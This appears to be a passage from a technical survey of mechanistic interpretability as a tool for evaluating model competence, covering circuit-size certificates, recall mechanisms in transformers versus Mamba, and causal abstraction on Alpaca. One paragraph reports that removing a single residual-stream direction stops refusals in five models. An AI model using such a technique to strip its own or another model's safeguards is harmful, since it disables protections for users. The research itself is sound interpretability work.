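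Nobody knows the true circuit for most models, so a high MIB score shows only that a method finds small circuits that behave like the model under MIB's chosen replacements. Mueller and colleagues partly address this by training a model to implement a known circuit for the indirect-object task, so they can check directly how well each method identifies the right connections.

### How many heads carry the answer

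He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, studied a narrower claim that they could test exhaustively. They used interchange interventions, activation patches whose result is predicted in advance. A base prompt ends "John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A donor prompt is the same except that it ends "Mary gave a drink to" and should continue with "John". The researchers run the base prompt but replace the outputs of a chosen set of heads, at the last word only, with those heads' outputs from the donor prompt. The swap succeeds if the model then prefers "John". They define circuit size as the smallest number of heads that can be swapped with a success rate above a threshold, usually 90%.

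They compared GPT-2 small with five models from a Stanford project that have the same architecture and differ from one another only in their random seed. For each model, they took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts, about 33.6 million swaps per model. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and all 10,296 pairs of heads, in case a smaller sufficient set lay outside the 14.

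| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Size at 90% | Size at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

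At nearly equal accuracy, GPT-2 small needs three heads and the other models each need two. The random seed may not explain this difference, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately and the Stanford models scale their attention differently. The 95% column is better evidence about seeds, because there some of the five Stanford models need two heads and others need three.

Circuit size also depends heavily on the threshold. The best three heads in GPT-2 small exceed the 90% threshold by only half a percentage point, so a 91% threshold would give a circuit of four heads. In the model with seed 21, the circuit size at a 95% threshold rose from two heads to three and returned to two during the second half of training, because the success rate of the best pair dipped from 95.8% to about 94% and then recovered. Task accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2% during this period. The change in circuit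 size therefore reflects a small change in a continuous quantity rather than a new mechanism.

These small numbers are compatible with Wang and colleagues' 26 heads. The three heads in GPT-2 small are all S-inhibition heads. When donor outputs replace theirs, the name movers copy the other name, so the rest of the circuit is still working. Circuit size here is the number of heads at one point where a swap can redirect the answer, not the number of heads the task requires.

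He and colleagues found similar variety in 30 recurrent networks that had learned to report whether the number of ones so far in a sequence was odd or even. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward, which in these networks consisted of six units. To test a set of units, the researchers replaced their values partway through one sequence with values from another, then checked whether the final answer changed as it should. At the 90% threshold, two units were enough in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

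All 30 networks answered correctly on all 64 possible sequences of six digits, so they performed equally well on that task despite their different circuits. The difference could matter on longer sequences, which the networks did not see in training.

### What a certificate costs

An auditor usually can't test every subset on every prompt, so they have to work from a sample. Testing many candidate sets on the same prompts and reporting whether the best one clears the threshold favours sets that happened to do well on those prompts. For the six GPT-2 models, He and colleagues tried this method on claims that were false by half a percentage point. It accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

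Their alternative is a certificate, a rule that keeps collecting results and accepts the claim only once the evidence is strong enough. It accepts a false claim with probability at most *α*, however long the experiment runs. They prove that any certificate that is sure to accept a given true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/*α*) ÷ *D**

interventions, where the logarithm is natural. *D** measures how much evidence one intervention provides, on average, against the closest mechanism for which the claim would be false. For the claim that some set's success rate exceeds a threshold *τ*, when the best set's true rate is *μ*, it is

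*D** = *μ* log(*μ*/*τ*) + (1 − *μ*) log((1 − *μ*)/(1 − *τ*))

For a true rate of 94%, a threshold of 90% and *α* = 0.05, log(1/0.05) is about 3.00 and *D** is 0.94 × 0.0435 − 0.06 × 0.511, or about 0.0102. Dividing the first by the second gives a minimum of about 293 interventions. In one of the recurrent networks with these values, He and colleagues needed a median of about 1,280 interventions to obtain their certificate, partly because they also had to find a successful set among 42 candidates.

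With a true rate of 92%, the minimum number of interventions rises to about 1,260 and the actual median to about 5,810. Halving the distance between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed to certify a claim. This is why certifying that three heads are enough in GPT-2 small took a median of 93,916 interventions, while certifying the pair in the model with seed 21 took 528.

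If *D** is zero, no amount of data can distinguish two mechanisms. This happens when an evaluator sees only outputs and both mechanisms produce the same ones. He and colleagues built such a pair, one network with feedback connections and one without. The networks' outputs matched exactly at the chosen delay, but recording a single internal unit gave expected odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

The researchers then applied the method to seven instruction-tuned language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were identifying the indirect object, recalling capital cities and answering simple multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads, then wrote down their claims and the predicted number of interventions before the final test. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number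 of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims. The three claims they could not certify all concerned a 98% threshold in the smallest model, where the best sets succeeded on 98.0% to 98.1% of trials. Every certified set also cleared its threshold on new prompts.

Claims of the form "at most three heads are enough" are relatively easy to prove because one successful set is sufficient. To show that no smaller set works, an auditor has to rule out each of them. Ruling out the pairs of heads in one model took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions. He and colleagues determined the exact circuit size at the 90% threshold for only six of the 16 combinations of model and task.

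### Certified heads and the intended algorithm

Certifying which components carry a variable does not show that the model uses the intended algorithm. In He and colleagues' prompts, the recipient is always the name that occurs once. A model that outputs the unrepeated name would therefore respond to every prompt and every successful swap in the same way as a model that works out who receives the drink, so even a certified success rate of 100% would not distinguish them.

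The same limitation applies to their audit of refusals. In five models that refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests, they certified that removing a single direction from the residual stream nearly always stops the refusals. After the removal, the models refused at most 1.4% of the requests. This shows that the refusals depend on that direction, which is useful to anyone worried about tampering. But the result could be the same whether a model recognises harm from the meaning of a request or from a few alarming words.

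Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design prompts where looking for the unrepeated name would fail. Since the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, they repeated both names. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, a second sentence says that Mary had a good day, and in the last sentence John gives someone a bottle of milk. The correct answer is still "Mary", but the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

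On sentences like these, the three-step algorithm drops both names, leaving nothing to output. The model did much better than chance, so it must use some other information. Wang and colleagues observed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their analysis of the circuit did not cover. They also acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

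Picking whichever of the two names appears only once is acceptable for sentences built from the original templates, but it is a shortcut in ordinary English, where any name may occur twice.

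## Associative recall: comparing architectures by mechanism

He and colleagues compared models with the same architecture. Researchers also compare different architectures, often to find a cheaper replacement for the transformer, and associative recall is one of their standard tests. The model reads a list of pairs followed by one of the keys, such as

A 4 B 3 C 6 B

and has to output the value that came with that key, which is 3. The pairs are random and differ from list to list, so a model can't learn in training that B goes with 3.

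A transformer can look back at every earlier token, but the memory this requires grows with the length of the text. State space models, such as Mamba, compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size state that they update after each token. This keeps their memory use constant, but they may lose details. *Zoology* (2023) compared 17 language models and found that the ability to recall information from earlier in the text explained 82% of the gap in prediction quality between attention models and gated-convolution models.

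### The induction mechanism

Transformers generally solve this task with induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the circuit as a pair of attention heads in different layers. On the example, it works as follows:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "3" attends to the "B" just before it and adds a signal to the residual stream at "3", meaning "the token before this one was B".
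2. In the second layer, an induction head at the final "B" looks for a position with that signal and finds "3".
3. The induction head copies "3" to the last position, which raises its logit.

A single layer of attention can't follow these steps. The final "B" could match the first "B", but the vector there contains nothing about "3", which comes later. The vector at "3" doesn't yet contain anything about "B".

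### Where each architecture stores the link

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained two-layer models of seven architectures on lists of 32 key-value pairs. They used interchange interventions to find where each model stores the link between a key and its value.

In the example, they would change the first "B" to another letter, such as "F", so that the list no longer contains the answer. They would then run the changed list but restore, at one position, the vector that passed from the first layer to the second in the original run. If restoring it at "3" brings back the answer, the first layer had stored the link there, as induction requires. If restoring it at the final "B" brings back the answer, the first layer had already retrieved it, which Arora and colleagues call direct retrieval.

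The table shows the average probability of the right answer for the largest models, which have vectors of 256 numbers. The Based architecture alternates short convolutions with linear attention, a form of attention that has a fixed-size state and needs less computation. The other non-transformers use various combinations of convolutions and recurrent states.

| Architecture | Original list | Key changed | Restored at the value | Restored at the last token |
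|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (transformer) | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 29.9% |
| BaseConv | 8.5% | 7.8% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| H3 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

BaseConv and H3 barely learned the task, so we can infer little about mechanism from their rows. The result is unusually clear for the other five. Restoring one position recovers nearly all of the lost performance, while restoring the other recovers almost none. The two mechanisms predict opposite results, so the experiment could have contradicted either one.

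### What the short convolution does

"Direct retrieval" describes what has happened by the end of the first layer, but not how it happened. A Mamba layer begins with a short convolution, which mixes each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. The state space component then carries information over longer distances. Mamba still learned the task when Arora and colleagues shortened the convolution to two tokens, but failed when they removed it or shortened it to one token, so that it mixed nothing.

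They then restored the convolution's output at single positions in the ten trained copies of Mamba that had learned the task to some degree. In nine, the information about "B" had moved to the next key, "C", where the convolution's four-token window covers "4", "B", "3" and "C". In the tenth, it had moved to "3". Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba does perform induction after all: the convolution forms the link, and the state space component retrieves the answer.

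Mamba therefore counts as using direct retrieval when researchers intervene between layers, and as using induction when they intervene inside a layer. Both descriptions are accurate, just as the Clock and the Pizza can be counted as one algorithm or two. But an evaluator who had decided in advance to accept only induction would have failed Mamba after the between-layer experiment and passed it after the within-layer one.

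Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out the retrieval step in a simplified Mamba whose convolution spans two tokens. Once the convolution has joined a key *k* to its value *v*, the model adds their product to a memory matrix *M*. To look up a query *q*, it multiplies the matrix by *q*:

*M* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + …

*Mq* = *v*₁(*k*₁·*q*) + *v*₂(*k*₂·*q*) + …

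If the keys' vectors have length 1 and hardly overlap, the matching pair contributes most of the result. Suppose B overlaps with A by 0.1 and with C by −0.2. Looking up B then returns the vector for "3", plus 0.1 times the vector for "4", minus 0.2 times the vector for "6". The answer is still clear, but every additional pair adds a little noise. The trained model's weights closely matched this account, and the model failed completely without its convolution.

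Other researchers dispute that Mamba needs the convolution. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) found that recurrent models learn the task only within a narrow range of learning rates, which a coarse search can miss. With careful tuning, its one-layer Mamba scored 98% without the convolution and 99% with it. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, repeated the check on its own small models. Tuning raised the score of a DeltaNet-style model without a convolution from 52% to 87%, but the paper's version of Mamba never exceeded about 17% without one.

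It is therefore unclear whether Mamba needs its convolution. The claim that trained Mamba models use it is better supported, because it comes from interventions on those models. Retraining without a component tests both what the architecture can do and what training can find.

### Keys and values that are not adjacent

In the standard task, the value always comes right after its key, so a model can link them by position alone. This wouldn't work in ordinary language, where the distance between linked words varies. John is linked to chicken in both "John had chicken and Mary had pork" and "John decided to have some chicken", but the two words are further apart in the second sentence.

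Arora and colleagues designed Associative Treecall to remove the fixed distance. They generate each document from a random grammar whose rules produce nested groups of symbols. The last symbol a rule produces is the parent of the others in its group, and the model has to name the parent of a given symbol. Other groups can come between a symbol and its parent, so the distance varies.

The architectures mostly used the same mechanisms as before. Attention and Based again stored the link at the value, and BaseConv, which learned this task, did the same. Mamba, DeltaNet, Hyena and H3 again used direct retrieval, though the layer that did it varied more. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every size, even though its convolution covers only four tokens.

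Without that convolution, Mamba still scored 93.4% at the largest size, slightly above Based, and restoring the vector at the value now brought back most of the performance. It had learned two-layer induction, much like a transformer. A finding about mechanism therefore applies to a particular trained model and task, and may not hold for the whole architecture.

### Whether the difference in mechanism matters

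Arora and colleagues argue that architectures with similar accuracy can still differ substantially, and that this justifies mechanistic evaluation. Their results on ordinary recall are a weak example, because the transformer scored 100% and Mamba about 90%, so an engineer could have chosen between them using the scores. Associative Treecall is a better example, since Mamba did at least as well as the transformer while using a different mechanism.

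Even there, an evaluator needs a reason to prefer one mechanism. An experiment in Arora and colleagues' appendix doesn't support their starting idea that induction is a sign of a robust solution. They withheld a fifth of the possible query–answer combinations from training and tested the models on them. The largest transformer's accuracy fell from 95.6% on familiar combinations to 68.1% on new ones. The transformer and Mamba generalised better than most other architectures, and H3, which also uses direct retrieval, beat Mamba at three of the five sizes. Arora and colleagues conclude that induction is no more general than direct retrieval. If the intended algorithm is any procedure that returns the right value, they have no grounds for calling direct retrieval a shortcut.

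The place where a model links neighbouring tokens did predict how many layers it needs. Architectures that split the task across two layers should fail with one, and on ordinary recall they did. Mamba needs only one layer, and its score rose from 91% to 96% when Arora and colleagues cut it from two layers to one. The induction account also implies that one attention layer is enough if something else links neighbouring tokens. Okpekpe and Orvieto's one-layer transformer scored 2%, and adding a short convolution raised this to 99%. Training and scoring the models would have revealed these effects, but the mechanism gave a reason to expect them.

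### More pairs and longer sequences

Koren and colleagues used their account of Mamba's memory to predict how accuracy falls as the number of pairs grows. For a single query in the simplified model, the probability of a correct answer is roughly

Φ(√(*ND* ÷ (*F* + *N*)) − √(2 ln *V*))

where *F* is the number of pairs, *V* is the vocabulary size, *D* is the length of each token's vector and *N* is the state size. Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With *V* = 1,024, *D* = 64 and *N* = 16, the formula gives about 97% for 16 pairs, 81% for 32 and 44% for 64. Its predictions closely matched the best trained copies of the simplified model. They also fitted full Mamba models after the researchers adjusted one constant to the data.

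This practical prediction comes from a mechanism and covers list sizes that nobody has tested, but it doesn't show that direct retrieval is worse than induction. Koren and colleagues also prove that any recurrent model with a fixed-size state needs memory proportional to the number of pairs. The Based architecture has such a state, so the limit applies to it too, even though it stores the link in the same place as a transformer.

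Some failures come from training. In *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (2024), You, Tang and colleagues trained a Mamba model on sequences that began with the pairs, followed by queries scattered among random tokens. It scored 99.7% on new sequences of this kind but only 15.4% when the pairs came at the end. The model had learned to look near the beginning, a shortcut that this simple behavioural test exposed. Transformers can have a similar weakness. When Boesch and Wee varied the position of the pairs during training, transformers that encoded absolute positions failed in all five runs, while those that encoded relative distances succeeded in six of ten.

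Boesch and Wee also found a failure that looked like a limit of recurrent models. They put four pairs at the start of a sequence, followed by distracting tokens and then the query. Three kinds of recurrent model scored no better than guessing at every length from 64 to 256 tokens, while a transformer was always right. Yet some of the same recurrent models could store 32 pairs without distractors.

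The researchers then varied the distance between the pairs and the query during training, without changing the architecture. On sequences of 64 tokens, seven of ten runs succeeded, some with perfect scores. When they instead trained on several queries per sequence at a fixed distance, only one of ten runs succeeded. An evaluator would therefore have been wrong to blame the original failure on the architecture.

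### From synthetic lists to language models

Arora and colleagues' comparison was easier than most mechanistic evaluations for several reasons. Because the lists were synthetic, the researchers knew exactly which tokens were the key, the value and the query, so they knew where to intervene. They trained the models from scratch, about 200 in each experiment, so the models could not answer from outside knowledge. They also had to show only that the same intervention affects two models differently, which is much easier than fully explaining either model or judging whether it is competent.

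Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied language models with seven or eight billion parameters and found instead that transformers and state space models share a two-stage mechanism. On a multiple-choice question, a gather head condenses each answer option into its last token, and an aggregate head in a later layer uses these summaries to select a letter. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Arora and colleagues' use of shallow models and synthetic tasks.

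The mechanism depends on very few heads. In a version of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B with many layers removed, disabling either of two heads reduced accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU from 66% to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. State space models perform the same two stages less precisely. Their gather heads mix in tokens from neighbouring options, and their aggregate heads spread weight over tokens near the summaries.

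An evaluator would learn more about these models from how well each stage works than from the name of the mechanism. Bick and colleagues trained a state space model to imitate Llama one layer at a time. The state space model nearly matched Llama on tests of factual and commonsense knowledge but scored 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. They replaced single layers with Llama's originals. Most replacements made little difference or did harm, but restoring the layer with the main aggregate heads raised the score to 50%, and restoring just one of those heads raised it to 44%.

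## Comparing prices in Alpaca: testing a network against a stated algorithm

Causal abstraction starts with a candidate algorithm and tests whether a network implements it, whereas in most of the cases so far researchers started with the network and worked towards a description of its algorithm. The researcher writes the candidate algorithm as a short program with named variables, then assigns each variable to a part of the network. The program is an abstraction of the network if changing any variable affects the program's output in the same way as changing the matching part affects the network's. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Geiger and colleagues, sets out the theory and proposes it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. The method suits an evaluator well because the program can be the intended algorithm.

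### Two prompts and a swap

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the idea to a language model that judges prices. Each prompt tells the model to say yes only if an item costs between two amounts and otherwise no, then gives a price. One program for this task is:

1. Set *P* to true if the price is above the lower bound.
2. Set *Q* to true if the price is below the upper bound.
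3. Answer "yes" if *P* and *Q* are both true, and otherwise "no".

Interchange interventions test this by running the network on a base prompt while overwriting the part that supposedly holds *P* with that part's value from a donor prompt.

| Run | Bounds | Price | *P* | *Q* | Answer under the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.00 to 6.00 | 1.50 | false | true | no |
| Donor | 3.00 to 7.00 | 9.00 | true | false | no |
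| Base with the donor's *P* | 2.00 to 6.00 | 1.50 | true | true | yes |

The correct answer to both prompts is "no", yet the swap should produce a "yes". If the overwritten part held only the model's finished answer, the swap would replace one "no" with another, so the output would not change. This swap, if it succeeds, is therefore much more informative than one that simply copies the donor's answer.

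Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network and the program agree:

IIA = swaps with matching outputs ÷ all swaps

If they agree on 860 of 1,000 swaps, the IIA is 86%. If they agreed on every possible swap, the program would be an exact abstraction under the chosen mapping. But with only two possible answers, a meaningless mapping can score 50% or more, so the IIA has to be compared with a baseline.

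### Searching for the variables

Wu and colleagues tested Alpaca, a version of the language model LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Prices and bounds were random amounts from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars. They kept the bounds between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside that range. Within it, the model answered 85% of the questions correctly.

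Alpaca's residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each token position, and a variable like *P* could be spread over many of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions in the stream that carry the variable. For a single direction *w* of length 1, the swap is

*h*′ = *h*(base) + (*w*·*h*(donor) − *w*·*h*(base))*w*

Suppose *w* is (0.6, 0.8), the base activation is (5, 0) and the donor activation is (0, 5). The base's component along *w* is 3 and the donor's is 4, so the swap adds *w* to the base, giving (5.6, 0.8). This new activation has the donor's component of 4 along *w* and keeps the base's component perpendicular to *w*.

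The search starts from arbitrary directions, performs many swaps and compares the network's answers with the program's. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions, but not the network's weights, to make the answers match as often as possible. Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many directions each variable needs, which turned out to be 5–10% of the 4,096. They ran it at seven layers and at every token from the first digit of the price onwards.

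They compared four programs. The first is the one above, and the second is a less detailed version with *P* as its only variable. The third finds the midpoint between the bounds and checks whether the price's distance from it is at most half the gap between the bounds. The fourth passes the two bounds along as a single variable and compares the price with them at the end. All four give the right answer on every input, so Alpaca's answers alone could not distinguish between them.

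| Program | Variable swapped | Best IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | *P* | 90% | about 50% |
| Left and right boundary | *P* and *Q* | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint distance | the midpoint | 70% | about 60% |
| Bracket identity | the pair of bounds | 72% | about 60% |

The two boundary programs scored clearly higher than the others, and they are compatible because one only leaves out a detail of the other. Their scores slightly exceed Alpaca's 85% accuracy, which can happen when a swap moves the model into a better state than it reached on its own. The evidence against the other programs is weaker. Wu and colleagues searched from the price onwards, so they could have missed a midpoint that the model stores earlier, where the bounds appear. They acknowledge that a failed search does not prove a variable is absent.

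### Whether the mapping carries over

Because DAS trains the directions to make the program look right, a high score on familiar prompts could be due to overfitting. Wu and colleagues therefore tested the directions on prompts they had not used in the search. The directions they found for *P* with the bounds 5.49 and 8.49 scored 94% with those bounds and 95% with the bounds 2.51 and 5.51. For the two-variable program, the best score was 83% both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

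The researchers also ran the search on a LLaMA model with random weights. This model could not do the task, but some mappings still reached an IIA of 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). They could even find directions that made the random model favour the words "dog" and "give". These mappings scored 0% on all the transfer tests, so the tests distinguished them from the mappings in Alpaca.

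The two-variable program still scored up to 71% on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, compared with 88% on prompts that Alpaca answered correctly. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on both sets of prompts and that its wrong answers are near misses. If so, many of these errors are failures of performance in Firestone's sense, and we would underrate the model if we judged it by its outputs.

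The result does not show how Alpaca decides that a price is above a bound, because the program treats each comparison as a single step. Every amount has one digit before the decimal point and two after it, so a network that compared prices as text, like the faulty sorting program, could score 100% on these swaps and still get 10.00 wrong. To find out how the network compares prices, an evaluator has to split the comparison into smaller steps or use a wider range of prices.

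### Paths that are normally unused

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) raises a different problem, which is that swapping part of an activation can change the output by a route the network does not normally use. For example, suppose a toy network's activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when the price is above the lower bound and −1 when it is below, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 on every ordinary input, but if it rose to 1, later layers would make the network output "yes".

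A researcher now swaps along the diagonal direction *w* = (0.71, 0.71). The base activation is (−1, 0) and the donor is (1, 0), so their components along *w* are about −0.71 and 0.71. The swap adds about 1.41 times *w* to the base and gives (0, 1). The second number rises to 1 and the answer changes to "yes", as the program predicted. Yet the network never uses this direction to compare prices on ordinary inputs, because the first number has no effect on the answer and the second never varies. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They show that it can also arise when the swap covers several directions, including on the indirect-object task.

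Wu and several co-authors from the Alpaca study replied in 2024. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), they argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the swaps, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how causality is defined. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports their further argument that an explanation found by DAS still lets researchers predict and control the model, which is enough to make it useful.

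That is a fair answer for someone who wants to steer a model, but it helps an evaluator much less. A verdict on competence is about how the network answers ordinary questions, and in the toy network the researcher can switch the answer at will without learning anything about that. Replacing the whole activation with the donor's would expose this case. It gives (1, 0), which later layers treat exactly like the base, so the answer stays the same. When two prompts differ only in the variable of interest, and a partial swap changes the output but the full swap does not, the researcher should suspect an unused path. Transfer tests like those on Alpaca might not reveal such a path, because it could respond the same way on new prompts.

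### Mappings that contain the algorithm

DAS uses a linear mapping, which rotates the activation and reads off some of the coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, almost any network counts as implementing almost any algorithm for its task.

The idea behind the proof is easier to follow in an extreme case, where a network has memorised the answer to every price question and compares nothing. Each prompt still produces a distinct activation, so a powerful enough mapping can identify the prompt from the activation, calculate *P* and *Q*, and place them in two separate coordinates, with everything else in the remaining ones. After a researcher swaps *P*, the mapping has to turn the altered coordinates back into an activation, and it can produce any activation that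 leads the network to the answer the program requires. The network's answer then matches the program's after every swap, but only because the mapping itself contains the program.

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
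- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable its own.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption holds almost surely for transformers with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it rarely does in practice.

They then trained such mappings for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using a reversible neural network of up to eight layers. The task was to identify the indirect object. The candidate program had one variable, which recorded whether the names followed the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". With a nonlinear mapping, the IIA was 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. It was also high for trained models too small to have learned the task.

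The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. With the eight-layer mapping, its IIA was nearly perfect throughout training, even before then. With a linear mapping, the IIA rose roughly as the model's accuracy did, so it carried some information about what the model had learned.

These experiments go further than the theorem by including random networks, which violate its last assumption. They also fall short of it, because training can fail to find a suitable mapping even when one exists. Sutter and colleagues also trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of vectors are alike, meaning that the vectors within each pair are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. One candidate program for that task copies the first vector and computes the answer from it. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping, probably because the mapping network was too small.

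The mappings also failed when the test prompts used different names from the training prompts. The same happened with Wu and colleagues' random LLaMA, which suggests a practical defence. An evaluator can require a simple mapping, run the same search on an untrained network, and accept a result only if it holds on new inputs. The Alpaca study did all three, so I don't think the theorem refutes it. But because of the theorem, researchers who report a high IIA should also specify which mappings they allowed.

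Restricting the mapping to linear functions also has a drawback, because it assumes that the network stores each variable along fixed directions. Some evidence goes against this assumption. Sutter and colleagues cite recurrent networks that store sequences in a nonlinear form, and language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear mapping can still isolate the plane that contains a circle, as with the circles in the modular addition networks. But a linear search will miss a variable stored in a more complicated form, so an evaluator might fail a network that uses the intended algorithm. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be, and researchers never settled the same question about probes.

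### Many explanations of one tiny network

Even with strict rules for the mapping, more than one program can pass. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, such as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for them to list all, or nearly all, of the possible explanations.

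In one approach, they looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They found 85 circuits that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently labelled as logical steps in 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. In the other approach, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms matched with an IIA of 100%, in 159 different ways altogether.

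Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further. Choosing the simplest explanation also failed to narrow them to one.

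The counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR is also an unusually weak test. It has only four inputs (apart from some random noise), so there are only 16 pairs of base and donor, and many mappings can pass so few tests. Price questions provide far more pairs. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ from their toy networks, but they want a reason why the problem would disappear. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

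They also suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it supports prediction and control. This seems right for judging competence in the XOR case, because every algorithm they counted gives the correct answer on all four inputs. An evaluator can therefore pass the network without choosing between them. Uniqueness matters more when a sound algorithm and a shortcut both fit, such as comparing Alpaca's prices by size and comparing them as text. Testing the network on new inputs where the two algorithms give different answers would help distinguish them, but a statistical certificate like those for the GPT-2 heads would not.

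### Predicting which answers will be right

If a mapping captures how a model gets its answers, it should help predict when the model will fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: price ranges, indirect objects, naming the country a city is in, the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, and following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. For each task, they used DAS to locate the variables of a program from earlier research. They then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the answer, such as using a different currency symbol, and tried to predict which of the model's answers were correct.

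Their main method, counterfactual simulation, doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new prompt. Suppose the model answers "yes" to a price question with an unfamiliar currency symbol. If it used its usual mechanism, *P* and *Q* must both have been true. The researchers copy the activations for *P* into a prompt that the model correctly answered "no" because the price was too low, which should change the answer to "yes". They repeat this with several such prompts and check *Q* in the same way. If the swaps often fail, the original "yes" probably did not come from the usual mechanism, and the researchers predict that this answer is wrong.

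Value probing, a method that takes less compute, trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the directions that DAS found. The classifier's confidence serves as the prediction, and it is low when the activation does not clearly match any of the values the classifier was trained to read.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that do not use the mechanism. One uses the probability the model gives to its own output. The other trains a probe on the last token of the prompt, using examples of right and wrong answers. The scores below are the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.50.

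| Task and change to the prompt | Model's own confidence (best version) | Probe on the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object, names in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Country of a city, both examples from Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting fifth option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

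Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten altered tests, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. On unaltered prompts, its advantage was small or absent. On the unaltered price-range prompts, for example, it scored 0.91, while the probe on the last token scored 0.96. Changing the currency symbol lowered the probe's score to 0.63. The probe had probably learned features that accompany errors in the original prompts but don't help cause them.

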